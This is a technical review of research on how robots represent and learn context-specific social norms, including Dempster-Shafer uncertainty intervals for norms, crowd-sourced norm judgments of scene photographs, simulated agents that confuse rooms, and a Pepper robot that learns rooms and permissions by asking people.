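# How robots learn context-specific social norms, and how norm models are connected to perception

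## What a context-specific norm is and what a robot needs to follow one

Social norms are a community's shared expectations about what people should, may or must not do. Many apply only in certain settings. For example, people expect quiet in a library but conversation in a restaurant. People will expect a robot that works in a hospital, a school or a home to follow such norms, so researchers have tried to write them in a form a machine can use, or to have the machine learn them.

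Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, illustrate the problem with a phone that rings in a library. Its owner answers, whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside in a normal voice. On their account, this satisfies all the norms that the situation brought to mind at once: one should answer when someone calls, one must not talk on the phone in a library, and one may whisper there briefly.

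### Norms, operators and contexts

Logicians mark the force of a norm with a deontic operator, a symbol that labels an action as obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). The duty to answer the phone takes an O, the ban on phone conversations an F, and the licence to whisper a P. Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as a conditional:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ (¬)D(A₁, …, Aₘ)

The Cs are conditions of the context, the As are actions or states, D is one of the operators, and the optional ¬ negates that operator. "Yelling is forbidden in a library" becomes in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, yelling), where X is whoever is in the library. Each norm also has a pair of numbers for how well the evidence supports it.

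The formula does not yet separate norms from other guides to action. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else. Values such as fairness differ from norms because they govern a much wider range of actions and settings. Under this definition, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that others follow and demand the behaviour, and acts as it does for that reason. A robot that is quiet in a library only because its loudspeaker is broken is therefore not complying with a norm.

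Researchers agree much less about what "context" means. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, searched 27,843 articles from robotics venues for "social context" and picked out 58 that used the term in their title or at least three times in the text. Only four of the 58 defined it. Two of those definitions were purely geometric, one based on the positions and velocities of other agents and the other on the angle at which two agents approach each other. Together, the four definitions cover the environment, the individual agents and the relations between them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give a more concrete list that includes the room, the time of day, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role. For norms, it is most useful to define context as the features of a setting that determine which norms apply, namely the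 place, the activity, and the people present and their roles.

The name of a place is rarely enough to tell a robot which norms apply. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle point out that a single library contains a checkout desk, restrooms and conference rooms, and that its norms may not have the same force in each. Sometimes the place does not matter. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of a joke that is acceptable about one's own family but offensive about a friend's.

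Norm activation is the selection of the norms that apply to the context the agent believes it is in. A robot that mistakes a reading room for a lobby will therefore select the norms of a lobby, even if its stored norms are accurate.

### Four properties of human norm systems

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argue that a robot collaborator needs a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. They ascribe four properties to the human norm system: flexible learning within a general logical format, structured representations, context-sensitive activation and continuous updating. Their proposal is theoretical, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) work out in more detail what such properties would require of a machine.

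Flexible learning means that people can learn norms from very different kinds of evidence and still state them all in the same general form. Malle, Bello and Scheutz distinguish explicit instruction, the behaviour of others, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Each source has gaps. Signs are rare, and spoken instructions may be even rarer. Watching people reveals little about prohibitions, since someone who obeys one usually does nothing visible. It also doesn't separate norms from wishes. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. Consequences help to tell the two apart, because waiting is a disadvantage to the individual, which suggests that people are following a norm. Disapproval reveals a prohibition clearly, but only after someone has broken it, and people rarely praise ordinary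 compliance.

A robot therefore has to combine sources, and the learning methods of the time did this poorly. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers agents' goals from their behaviour. Malle, Bello and Scheutz expect that such a learner in a classroom would infer that the teacher violates the norms the students follow, because it does not represent norms as specific to roles.

The demand for structured representation concerns what the robot stores and how it uses it. The type of norm has to reach the planner, the component that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In the 2019 scheme prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals that the robot already has, and prohibitions stop the pursuit of a goal when an action or outcome along the way falls under them. Strength matters too, since "it is suggested" and "it is required" are different instructions, and a robot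 that cannot satisfy every norm should choose the violation with the lowest cost. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put these elements into one expression:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context, A the action, D_f the deontic operator with its force f, and P the prevalence, or how far the community actually obeys the norm. This P is different from the P that marks a permission. Force and prevalence usually rise together, but when norms change, people sometimes keep demanding a behaviour that fewer and fewer of them show.

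A robot also needs to organise its stored norms, because a planner that compared every candidate action with every known norm could quickly run out of computing time. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest a network with widely held norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. They concede that little is known about how human norm networks are organised, so this part of their proposal is more a hypothesis than a specification.

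To study context-sensitive activation, Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of eight everyday scenes and asked them to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. Of the 80 most common prescriptions, ten for each scene, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. Prescriptions are thus much more context-specific than prohibitions, so a designer might reasonably give a robot some prohibitions that hold almost everywhere and specify prescriptions scene by scene.

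How people activate norms is an open question, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe two possible mechanisms. An agent could collect features until one context becomes likely, then activate all of that context's norms. Alternatively, single features such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech could each trigger their own norms, without the agent first identifying the context. A robot that identifies the context first can activate the wrong set of norms because of a single wrong label. One that responds to separate features loses only the norms attached to a feature it misses, but it depends on the right features appearing together.

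Because a robot's norms are continuously updated, no list of them is final. Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose to begin with a "Starting Norm Base" that researchers collect from the community in which the robot will work. The system then suggests actions for given contexts and updates the norm base from users' comments, both before and after deployment. The 2019 paper likewise favours a hybrid of built-in and learned norms as the safest course for the foreseeable future, partly because few people would want a robot to learn by trial and error what offends them.

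### Why designers want robots to learn norms

A programmer can write the rule against yelling in a library in one line, but a robot would need many such rules, and they would often be wrong elsewhere. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* notes that smiling at strangers may seem warm in one society and rude or flirtatious in another. Norms also vary between rooms. *Mind the Context* (2026), a paper on robots that learn in a sequence of changing environments, starts from the observation that even when people stand in similar positions around a robot, the appropriate action depends on the kind of space they are in.

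Most social norms are also unwritten. Laws and regulations spell out some norms, but Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle observe that social and moral norms are expressed mainly in people's behavior, so the programmer has no text to transcribe. Even when a norm is written down, someone has to translate it into logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) cites this manual encoding as a reason to try language models instead.

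Many systems learn from pooled human ratings of robot actions, which assumes that people share one idea of what is appropriate. *StARS* (2026) criticises this practice because it hides real disagreement. An average rating doesn't separate a norm's force from its prevalence. A middling average can come from a mild norm that everyone accepts or from a strict one that half the community rejects, and a robot should probably treat these cases differently.

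### Connecting norms to sensors

Before a robot can use a rule that begins with in(library, X), it has to establish that it is in a library. Grounding means tying a symbol in a norm to something that sensors can measure. For "library", this may be the output of a scene recognition program, which classifies camera images by type of place. "Too close" may be a distance in metres, although the right distance varies with the setting. "Owner" is harder to ground because ownership usually isn't visible in an image, so the robot has to be told or to remember who used the object before.

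Scene recognition therefore supplies one part of the context and leaves out activities and roles. In 2019 Malle, Bello and Scheutz considered machines unable to recognise the relations that define a context, such as a particular person in a particular role performing an action in a particular space. That assessment predates vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Chowdhury and colleagues gave five such models 30 short stories about everyday norms, including knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a line, and 30 four-panel comic strips drawn from the same stories. The models answered questions about what the norm was, whether someone broke it and how bystanders reacted. The two best, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, scored above 96% on the written stories, but the models as a group did worse on the pictures. Even the pictures were easier to interpret than a robot's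 camera feed, because GPT-4o had generated them to tell the story.

### Four levels of testing

A norm model can succeed in very different kinds of test. Malle, Rosen and colleagues plan to start with a question-and-answer game about given contexts, then move to a simulated robot in virtual reality and finally to a physical robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a similar path from software to simulated robots to real ones, to find ethical faults before deployment. The physical stage is worth dividing in two, which gives four levels.

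| Level | Where the input comes from | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Photographs, texts or ratings that researchers collected beforehand | Whether the system can turn a correct answer into an action |
| Simulation | A software world, which often supplies the context label as well | Whether real sensors would deliver the same information |
| Staged physical demonstration | The robot's own sensors, in a scene that researchers arranged | Whether the behaviour holds up when nobody has arranged the scene |
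| Everyday use | The robot's own sensors, among people who are going about their business | Whether the result carries over to other places and communities |

*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) belongs to the level of recorded data. It tests in text alone whether language models can use norms to work out what a speaker is referring to, and it lists the absence of perceptual cues and physical affordances (what objects allow one to do with them) as a limitation. The difference between a staged demonstration and everyday use matters more for norms than for most robot skills. Thompson and colleagues quote a robotics paper that concedes that the limited roles of participants and the experimental environment make "quite a different social context" from the one in which robots will eventually operate. A gripper that lifts a cup in the laboratory will probably lift it in a kitchen, but people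 who have agreed to take part in an experiment may tolerate things from a robot that they would object to at home. The laboratory can therefore change the norms being tested.

### Formal models without robots, and robots without explicit norms

Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed attempts to build ethical theories into machines. About a quarter of them used a robot, real or simulated. Roughly three in four needed a person to prepare the input by hand, so the step from sensor data to symbols was missing. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, and the survey lists the 2017 proposal by Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil as having none. The survey is six years old and covers medical and military ethics as well as everyday norms, so its percentages are a rough guide at best. But in 2026 Chowdhury and colleagues still describe symbolic work on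 norms as confined to simplified environments.

Robots that learn directly from people tend to have the opposite weakness. They may behave acceptably, but they contain no norm that anyone could inspect. Malle, Bello and Scheutz object that systems which learn only how to behave "cannot express what they have learned", and that without represented norms they cannot detect when two norms conflict. A few algorithms of that period did learn explicit norms from observed behaviour, so learning does not have to produce this weakness. Most users may not care how a robot stores its rules as long as it behaves well, but once it makes a mistake, someone has to find out whether it held the wrong norm or misperceived the situation, and its past good behaviour does not settle that.

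A model that keeps its voice down in a library may be following the rule it was given or repeating a habit from its training data. If it is repeating a habit, it would still whisper in a library that asked visitors to speak up. Two recent benchmarks try to distinguish these causes by observing behaviour. *LUDIUS* (2026), which tests language models as controllers of a simulated household robot, reverses the relevant house rules in 11 episodes and checks whether models that passed under the original rules still pass. *NormGym* (2026) uses 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, which an agent can discover only through interaction, including the public sanction that follows a violation.

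## Norms with uncertainty intervals, learned from human judgments of photographs

In plain deontic logic a norm either holds or does not, but a newcomer to a library has only partial evidence about what people may do there. Sarathy and colleagues therefore gave each norm an uncertainty interval, two numbers that represent the evidence for it, and built an algorithm that computes the interval from people's answers about photographs. In a second 2017 paper, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle used the algorithm to simulate two agents that learn norms as they walk from one setting into another. This work used recorded data and simulation, without a robot.

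### Two experiments with photographs

In the first experiment, called the generation experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw four pictures from a set of eight that showed a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a jogging path, a restaurant, a harvest and a public bathroom. They had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some participants typed actions that people are allowed to do there, others typed actions that are not allowed, and the rest typed actions that people are supposed to do.

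People agreed strongly on a few central permissions and much less on the rest. For the library, 84% listed reading and 68% listed studying. Sitting and checking out books were each listed by 47%, and using computers, learning and being quiet were each listed by 32%. For the jogging path, 87% listed walking and 87% listed running, but only 27% listed looking at birds, the seventh most common answer. The most widely shared permissions also came to mind early. On average, reading came about second in people's lists, while in a random order it would have come about fourth.

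The permissions that people thought of first were mostly specific to one scene. Among the 56 entries in the top-seven lists for eight scenes, Sarathy and colleagues found only five actions that appeared in more than one scene. In their second paper, they report that 84% of permissions were unique, somewhat less than five in 56 would suggest.

Researchers can't tell from a list of actions whether people would also allow the ones they didn't mention. The second experiment, on detection, asked 360 people about specific actions. Each picture came with 14 actions, shown one after another. Depending on their group, participants judged whether each action was permitted, whether it was prescribed, or whether it was prohibited. Seven actions were "local", meaning that people in the first experiment had often listed them for that scene. The other seven were "imported" from the lists for other scenes.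 For the library, the imported permissions included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant).

Across all scenes, participants accepted 97.2% of the local permissions and 66.1% of the imported ones. The gap was widest in the library, where they accepted 99% of local permissions and 43% of imported ones. On the jogging path, where fewer things are out of place, they accepted 99% and 75%.

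Both results suggest that the lists leave out many actions people consider permissible. Only a third of people listed computers for the library, yet almost everyone agreed to such actions when asked. People also accepted two thirds of imported actions, so many permissions carry over to scenes for which nobody lists them. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) give a fuller account of what appears to be the same detection experiment and caution that norms may be less context-specific than the listing task suggested. They excluded 17 participants who had said yes to at most five of 28 local actions. This probably removed people who had misunderstood the task, but it also slightly raises the acceptance rate for local actions.

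The 2021 paper separates the results by type of norm. For prescriptions, participants said yes to 95% of local actions and 51% of non-local ones. For prohibitions, the figures were 83% and 68%. Participants also took longer over prohibitions, about 1.5 seconds for a local prohibition compared with 1.1 seconds for a local prescription. Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene brings prescriptions to mind at once, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when someone proposes the action. The 2017 papers tested their algorithm only on permissions. Prohibitions, which designers may care about most, would have given it data that differed less between contexts.

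People in the first experiment appear to have reported norms rather than simply typing whatever the picture suggested to them. In a replication, researchers asked another group what came to mind in each scene, and only one of the ten most common prescriptions for the restaurant matched one of the ten most common associations.

### From a plain norm to an interval

Sarathy and colleagues put the interval in front of the conditional. The obligation to be quiet in a library then reads:

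[α, β] :: in(library, X) ⇒ O state(X, quiet)

They call this a belief-theoretic norm. Here α is the support for the norm and β is the most support the evidence allows. In their example, this obligation has the interval [0.9, 1] and the permission to read has [0.8, 0.95]. An obligation to talk has [0, 0.3], which means there is good evidence that no such obligation exists. The ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6], so the evidence for it is inconclusive. A norm with the interval [1, 1] is an ordinary norm of deontic logic.

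The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. It starts from a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, called the frame of discernment. Ordinary probability theory divides a total of 1 among the individual possibilities, whereas Dempster-Shafer theory divides it among sets of possibilities. Each set's share is called its mass. When evidence doesn't distinguish between two possibilities, its mass can therefore go to the pair, and mass on the whole frame represents missing evidence.

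Two quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a statement A is the total mass of all sets that guarantee A, and its plausibility is whatever belief in the opposite leaves over:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) for all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Suppose a learner assigns a mass of 0.3 to "talking is forbidden here" and 0.4 to "talking is not forbidden here", and leaves the remaining 0.3 uncommitted. The statement "talking is forbidden here" then has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which gives the interval [0.3, 0.6] from the illustration.

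An uncertainty interval can distinguish ignorance from evenly mixed evidence, while a single probability cannot. A probability of 0.5 fits both someone who knows nothing about a library's norms and someone who has seen half of a hundred visitors follow a particular norm. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the first person has the interval [0, 1], and the second has a narrow interval around 0.5. The theory also doesn't require prior probabilities, which would be hard to justify for the norms of an unfamiliar place.

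Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, use the same theory to learn norms from English sentences. To show how it handles ambiguity, they describe a child visiting a steakhouse for the first time. Another child throws peanut shells on the floor and nobody objects. The newcomer can infer that this is not forbidden but cannot tell whether it is obligatory or optional, so the mass goes to the pair {obligatory, optional}.

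Their example also shows a weakness of the 2017 format. Olson and Forbus treat obligatory, optional and impermissible as mutually exclusive, so evidence for one lowers the plausibility of the others. Sarathy and colleagues give each operator its own interval and learn each type of norm separately. The format would therefore let a robot hold strong support for both a permission to talk and a ban on talking in the same room, and some other component would have to detect the conflict.

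### How the algorithm updates an interval

The algorithm learns one norm frame at a time. A norm frame is a set of norms with the same context and the same operator, such as all the permissions for a library. One person's yes-or-no answers to the k questions in a frame form a string of k ones and zeros, and the algorithm treats each of the 2ᵏ possible strings as a hypothesis. The 14 actions of the detection experiment would give 16,384 hypotheses, and each further action would double the number.

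The advantage of this frame is that it can represent dependencies between norms, for instance that people who object to talking also object to yelling. But the algorithm returns only one interval for each norm, so components that use its output get no information about these dependencies. In both papers, the researchers ran the algorithm on six actions per context, which limits the frame to 64 hypotheses.

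At the start, all mass lies on the whole frame and every norm has the interval [0, 1]. The algorithm then takes one person's answers d at a time and updates every norm N:

Bel_new = p₁·Bel_old + p₂·Bel(N|d)

Pl_new = p₁·Pl_old + p₂·Pl(N|d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. The first determines how much the earlier evidence counts and the second how much the new answers count. The conditional terms come from a formula by Fagin and Halpern, in which N∩d is the part of the answer where the norm holds and d\N the part where it fails:

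Bel(N|d) = Bel(N∩d) / [Bel(N∩d) + Pl(d\N)]

Pl(N|d) = Pl(N∩d) / [Pl(N∩d) + Bel(d\N)]

The belief and plausibility terms simplify when a person has answered every question, because the answer is then a single string in which the norm either holds or fails. If the person answered yes, d\N is empty and both terms equal 1. If the person answered no, N∩d is empty and both equal 0. The terms differ only when an answer is missing. The norm could then either hold or fail, so the belief term is 0 and the plausibility term is 1.

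With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, two people who say yes and a third who says no produce the following sequence:

| Answer | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Yes | [0.1, 1] | 0.9 |
| Yes | [0.19, 1] | 0.81 |
| No | [0.171, 0.9] | 0.729 |

A "yes" raises the lower bound and leaves an upper bound of 1 unchanged. The first "no" lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.9 and also lowers the lower bound from 0.19 to 0.171, because the earlier support is multiplied by 0.9.

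### What the width measures

The last column of the example follows a simple rule. Subtracting the belief update from the plausibility update gives the new width:

width_new = p₁·width_old + p₂·[Pl(N|d) − Bel(N|d)]

The bracket is zero for a complete answer, because its two terms are either both 1 or both 0. Each complete answer therefore multiplies the interval's width by p₁, so the width after n such answers is p₁ⁿ, whatever the answers were. Three yes answers would produce [0.271, 1], which is 0.729 wide, the same width as the interval from two yeses and a no.

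With complete answers and fixed weights, the width of the interval depends only on the number of observations. Disagreement shifts the interval's position without changing its width, so an evenly split community produces an interval as wide as that of a unanimous community of the same size. The derivation supports the description of the width in both 2017 papers as the amount of evidence, but not their claim that the uncertainty left at the end reflects imperfect agreement among participants.

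The published results confirm this. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report ten intervals for a simulated agent that always knew its context and had data on the norm. All ten are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, although the share of participants who said yes ranges from 32% to 100%. The interval is [0.63, 1.0] for reading in the library, which everyone accepted, and [0.27, 0.64] for talking there, which 42% accepted.

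A planner can still recover the level of agreement by dividing the lower bound by one minus the width. This works because the lower bound is the share of yes answers, with recent answers weighted more heavily, multiplied by one minus the width. For talking in the library, 0.27 divided by 0.63 gives 0.43, close to the actual 0.42. The division is necessary for measuring how divided people are, because the width alone would be misleading.

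All ten of the agent's intervals contain the actual share of yes answers, but the algorithm could not easily have failed this test. An interval built with this formula always contains the weighted share of yes answers, so it can miss the plain share only if the order of the answers was lopsided. The researchers present the result as evidence that the agent learned the norms. It does confirm that the arithmetic keeps the two contexts apart when someone labels them correctly.

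The order of the answers affects the result because each update discounts the earlier ones. If the "no" comes first in the worked example, the final interval is [0.19, 0.919] instead of [0.171, 0.9]. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle treat sensitivity to order as an option for the designer, and it could help where norms change over time. When people answer a questionnaire in no particular order, it only adds noise. Olson and Forbus avoid it by using Dempster's original rule of combination, which gives the same result in any order. For two "yes" answers and one "no", each with a mass of 0.1, that rule gives about [0.174, 0.917]. This interval is slightly wider than the other two, which both have a width of 0.729, because Dempster's rule rescales the masses when sources conflict. Disagreement therefore has a small effect on the width under that rule.

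### A walk from the library into a boardroom

The second paper uses the detection data to simulate an agent learning norms as it walks from the general area of a library into a boardroom. Participants' answers stand in for the behaviour the agent observes along the way. Each context has six permission norms. The researchers had answers for reading, talking, walking and listening in both settings, but for using computers only in the library and for drinking only in the boardroom.

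Agent 1 always knows where it is. Agent 2 is certain of its context at the beginning and at the end, but near the threshold it cannot tell the library from the boardroom, so it credits what it observes there to both, in varying proportions. Some of the intervals with which the two agents finish are:

| Permission | Share of yes answers | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
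| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Drinking in the boardroom | 0.72 | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

For the four actions with data in both settings, Agent 2's intervals are about 0.22 wide, compared with 0.37 for Agent 1. Narrower intervals usually indicate better evidence, but six of the ten intervals that can be compared with human answers don't contain the actual share of yes answers. Two of the six miss by only 0.01, which hardly matters, but those for talking and walking in the library are far off.

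Agent 2's intervals are narrower because it uses the threshold observations twice. Each observation narrows an interval even if it came from the wrong room, because the update doesn't account for that possibility. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had expected that an agent unsure of its context would be less certain of its norms, and also that the extra observations would narrow its intervals. Where there were answers from both rooms, only the second expectation was confirmed.

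The intervals are also in the wrong place, because people judge the two rooms differently. Everyone accepts talking in a boardroom, so boardroom answers that count towards the library make talking in the library look more acceptable than it is. Dividing the lower bound by one minus the width, as before, gives an implied acceptance of about 72% for talking in the library, compared with a true figure of 42%. The error is smaller for the boardroom, with an implied 88% instead of 100%, probably again because of the order of the observations. Those from the threshold come last for the library, when they weigh most, and first for the boardroom, where later observations outweigh them.

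Drinking in the library is the clearest case. No participant had judged this action, so Agent 1 ends with [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance. Agent 2 ends with [0.29, 0.89], and all of that support must have come from the boardroom. The interval implies about 72% acceptance, the same figure as for drinking in the boardroom. Agent 2 has wrongly applied the boardroom norm to the library, yet its interval is narrower than that of Agent 1, which made no mistake.

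Missing answers have the opposite effect, widening an interval towards [0, 1]. This probably explains why Agent 2's interval for using computers in the library, [0.36, 0.98], is much wider than Agent 1's [0.60, 0.96]. The boardroom data contained no answers about computers, so the misplaced observations added ignorance instead of false support. A context error is therefore most harmful where the other room has a clear norm.

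Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle propose that an agent like Agent 2 could compare its intervals with human consensus figures or another agent's intervals, and then correct its norms or improve its context detection. One of their criteria for agreement between agents is that the intervals overlap. By that criterion, the two agents would agree about talking in the library, since [0.27, 0.64] and [0.57, 0.78] overlap from 0.57 to 0.64. Leaving the doubtful part of each threshold observation uncommitted would be more direct. The interval would then stay wide, although its centre would still drift.

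A planner that relied on Agent 2's norms might let a robot chat in the library, and the robot would still be complying with every norm it held. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* ("doxastic" means concerning belief; Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) models an agent that chooses the decision with the lowest weighted sum of norm violations. It formally distinguishes choices that are optimal relative to the agent's beliefs from those that are optimal relative to the facts, and gives conditions under which the two coincide. They can differ when, for example, a robot at a doorway is confused about its setting.

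### Politeness norms in indirect requests

The learning rule does not depend on what the norms are about. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, applied it to requests that people phrase as something else. A restaurant guest who asks "Could I have some water?" wants water and has no interest in whether it would be possible. A robot waiter has to infer this, and the right inference depends on the setting. "I could use some water" is probably an order in a restaurant and may be just a remark between two people at a gym. Wen and colleagues write such a norm as

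u ∧ C ⇒[α, β] i

where u is the utterance, C the context and i the intention that the hearer may infer.

They followed the same two-step procedure as the 2017 work. First, 163 people on Mechanical Turk wrote down what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?", which produced 25 distinct intentions. Then 37 people on a college campus judged six candidate intentions for each of five sentences. Each person judged them in two of four contexts, which varied by place (a restaurant or a friend's house) and by whether the hearer was working as a waiter.

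The researchers learned norms at several levels of detail from these 74 sets of answers. A norm without any context could draw on all 74, a norm that specified either the place or the role on about 37, and a norm that specified both on only 18 or 19. Each added condition leaves fewer observations to learn from, which is a common drawback of context-specific learning.

Wen and colleagues attribute the width of their intervals to the number of data points, and their results also fit this explanation. For "Can you get some noodles?" addressed to a waiter, they list six intentions, with acceptance ranging from 27% to 84% of participants. All six intervals are about 0.267 wide. With twice as much data, the width should be the square of this, about 0.07, and the two context-free norms for which they give intervals have a width of 0.08.

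The order in which the algorithm read the answers also affected the intervals. Exactly 27% of participants thought the speaker was asking permission to have noodles, and the same share thought the speaker wanted the hearer to cook some, but the intervals are [0.194, 0.461] and [0.024, 0.291], respectively. If the answers were complete, only their order can explain the difference, and a robot that compared the two norms would wrongly prefer the first.

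The researchers selected norms for a robot to adopt by keeping those whose interval had its centre above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 left 115 norms and a threshold of 0.81 left six. They expect that a lower threshold would make the robot ask for clarification more often. They also suggest that the procedure can select norms with a suitable level of context-specificity, but the interval's width limits how high its centre can be. Even a unanimous norm has its centre at one minus half the width. If the weights were the same throughout, as the widths suggest, a norm learned from 20 answers would have an interval about 0.49 wide, with a centre no higher than roughly 0.75. The stricter threshold would then exclude every norm that specified both place and role, whatever people had answered, and none of the six remaining norms specifies both. Setting a threshold on the implied share of yes answers,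 together with a minimum number of observations, would separate the level of agreement from the number of answers.

Wen and colleagues did not try the learned norms on a robot, and name this as future work.

### What the learner receives ready-made

In all of these studies, people looked at the pictures or read the descriptions, while the algorithm received strings of ones and zeros with a context label attached, so it never had to recognize a library from a picture. In the simulated walk, the researchers also set how certain each agent was of its context at each moment, so the confusion at the threshold did not come from a scene recognition program. A real program might make other kinds of mistakes, such as being certain and wrong, which the simulation does not cover. Even the human participants in the generation study that Malle and colleagues describe did not get the whole context from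 the photographs, because a sentence before each picture told them which role to imagine, such as a farm worker.

The endorsements were also unusually direct evidence about norms. Participants judged whether an action was allowed by answering "Are you allowed to do this here?", whereas a robot in a library mostly sees behaviour. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle propose treating a quiet visitor as someone who endorses being quiet, but the visitor may have nobody to talk to. Their description of a library also includes a child running along the shelves, who by the same rule would count as endorsing running. Olson and Forbus store how common a behaviour is separately from whether people approve of it, because cheating is common but few people think it permissible.

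The 2017 format allows for unreliable sources by giving each source a mass. When answers are complete, however, this mass cancels out of the Fagin-Halpern ratios, so a designer who trusts the child less than the librarian has to lower p₂ for the child's data. The experiments weighted all participants equally, and nobody tried to mislead the algorithm. Olson and Forbus address that danger in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* by adding moral axioms and rules of deontic logic to a norm learner. Some researchers also object to using a sample's consensus as the target at all.

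An interval close to 1 means that a norm is well supported, but does not show how strict the norm is. People do distinguish degrees of strictness. In the four studies in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people consistently rank "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden".

These papers do not connect in(library, X) to a camera or a microphone. Researchers later reused the format on Pepper, a humanoid robot that learns about rooms and permissions by asking people.

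## A Pepper robot that learns rooms and permissions by asking

The 2017 norm learners worked from data that researchers had already labelled "library" or "boardroom". Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the same interval format on a physical Pepper robot that had to identify rooms with its own camera. They took the robot around the Pennsylvania State University campus. In each room, it guessed the type of room, asked the experimenter for the correct name, and then asked up to three questions about what it was allowed to do there.

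### From camera images to room categories

At each location, Pepper turned its head from side to side for 20 seconds while recording video at 320 by 240 pixels. A neural network, VGG-16, converted every image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that describes what the image looks like. The network had been pre-trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place, so images of similar places tend to have similar vectors.

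The learning itself happens on these vectors. Pepper used a method called CBCL-PR, which Ayub and Wagner (2023), in *CBCL-PR*, describe in full. It stores each room category as a set of clusters. The first kitchen image becomes the centre, or centroid, of the first kitchen cluster. For each further kitchen image x, the program finds the nearest kitchen centroid c. If the distance between them is below a threshold D, the image joins that cluster and shifts its centroid:

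c_new = (w·c + x) / (w + 1)

Here w is the number of images already in the cluster, so the tenth image moves the centroid a tenth of the way towards itself. If the distance is above D, the image starts a new cluster. Two bathrooms that look nothing alike therefore get separate centroids instead of one average that resembles neither.

Pepper uses the same threshold, D, to detect when it has entered an unknown kind of room. The program compares the new images with the centroids of all categories, and if the nearest is farther away than D, Pepper reports that it doesn't know the room. (One sentence in the 2020 paper reverses this, apparently by mistake.) If D is too small, the robot will treat an ordinary second kitchen as a new kind of room, and if D is too large, it will assign a new kind of room to an existing category.

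For familiar rooms, a small classifier decides which category fits best. If the robot trained this classifier only on the latest room, the classifier would lose the earlier categories, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to store old images and train on them again, but a robot has limited memory. CBCL-PR discards the images and keeps only each cluster's centroid and covariance matrix, which describes how the image vectors were spread around the centroid. Before each round of training, it draws random vectors from a normal distribution with that centroid and covariance to stand in for the old images, and mixes them with the vectors of the new room.

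### Ten locations on one campus

The researchers tested Pepper in ten locations, two each from five categories: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. Pepper correctly reported four of the five new categories as unknown and correctly named four of the five rooms whose category it had already learned. Learning a location took about 58 seconds, including 30 for recording and 11 for extracting features. Pepper could do the last 11 seconds of computation while moving on, so it had to stay in a room for only 47 seconds, plus about ten for the questions about norms.

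The test of known categories was fair because Pepper saw a different room of each category the second time. To recognise the second bathroom, it had to generalise from a single example that looked very different. According to the 2023 paper, many earlier robot studies trained and tested on the same objects.

Five trials are too few to show how often the method works. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The first of the five new categories was also trivial, because Pepper had no stored rooms to confuse it with. And although the categories were new to Pepper's memory, the network that produced the feature vectors had already learned to tell such places apart from its training on Places365, which contains kitchens, libraries and other ordinary rooms.

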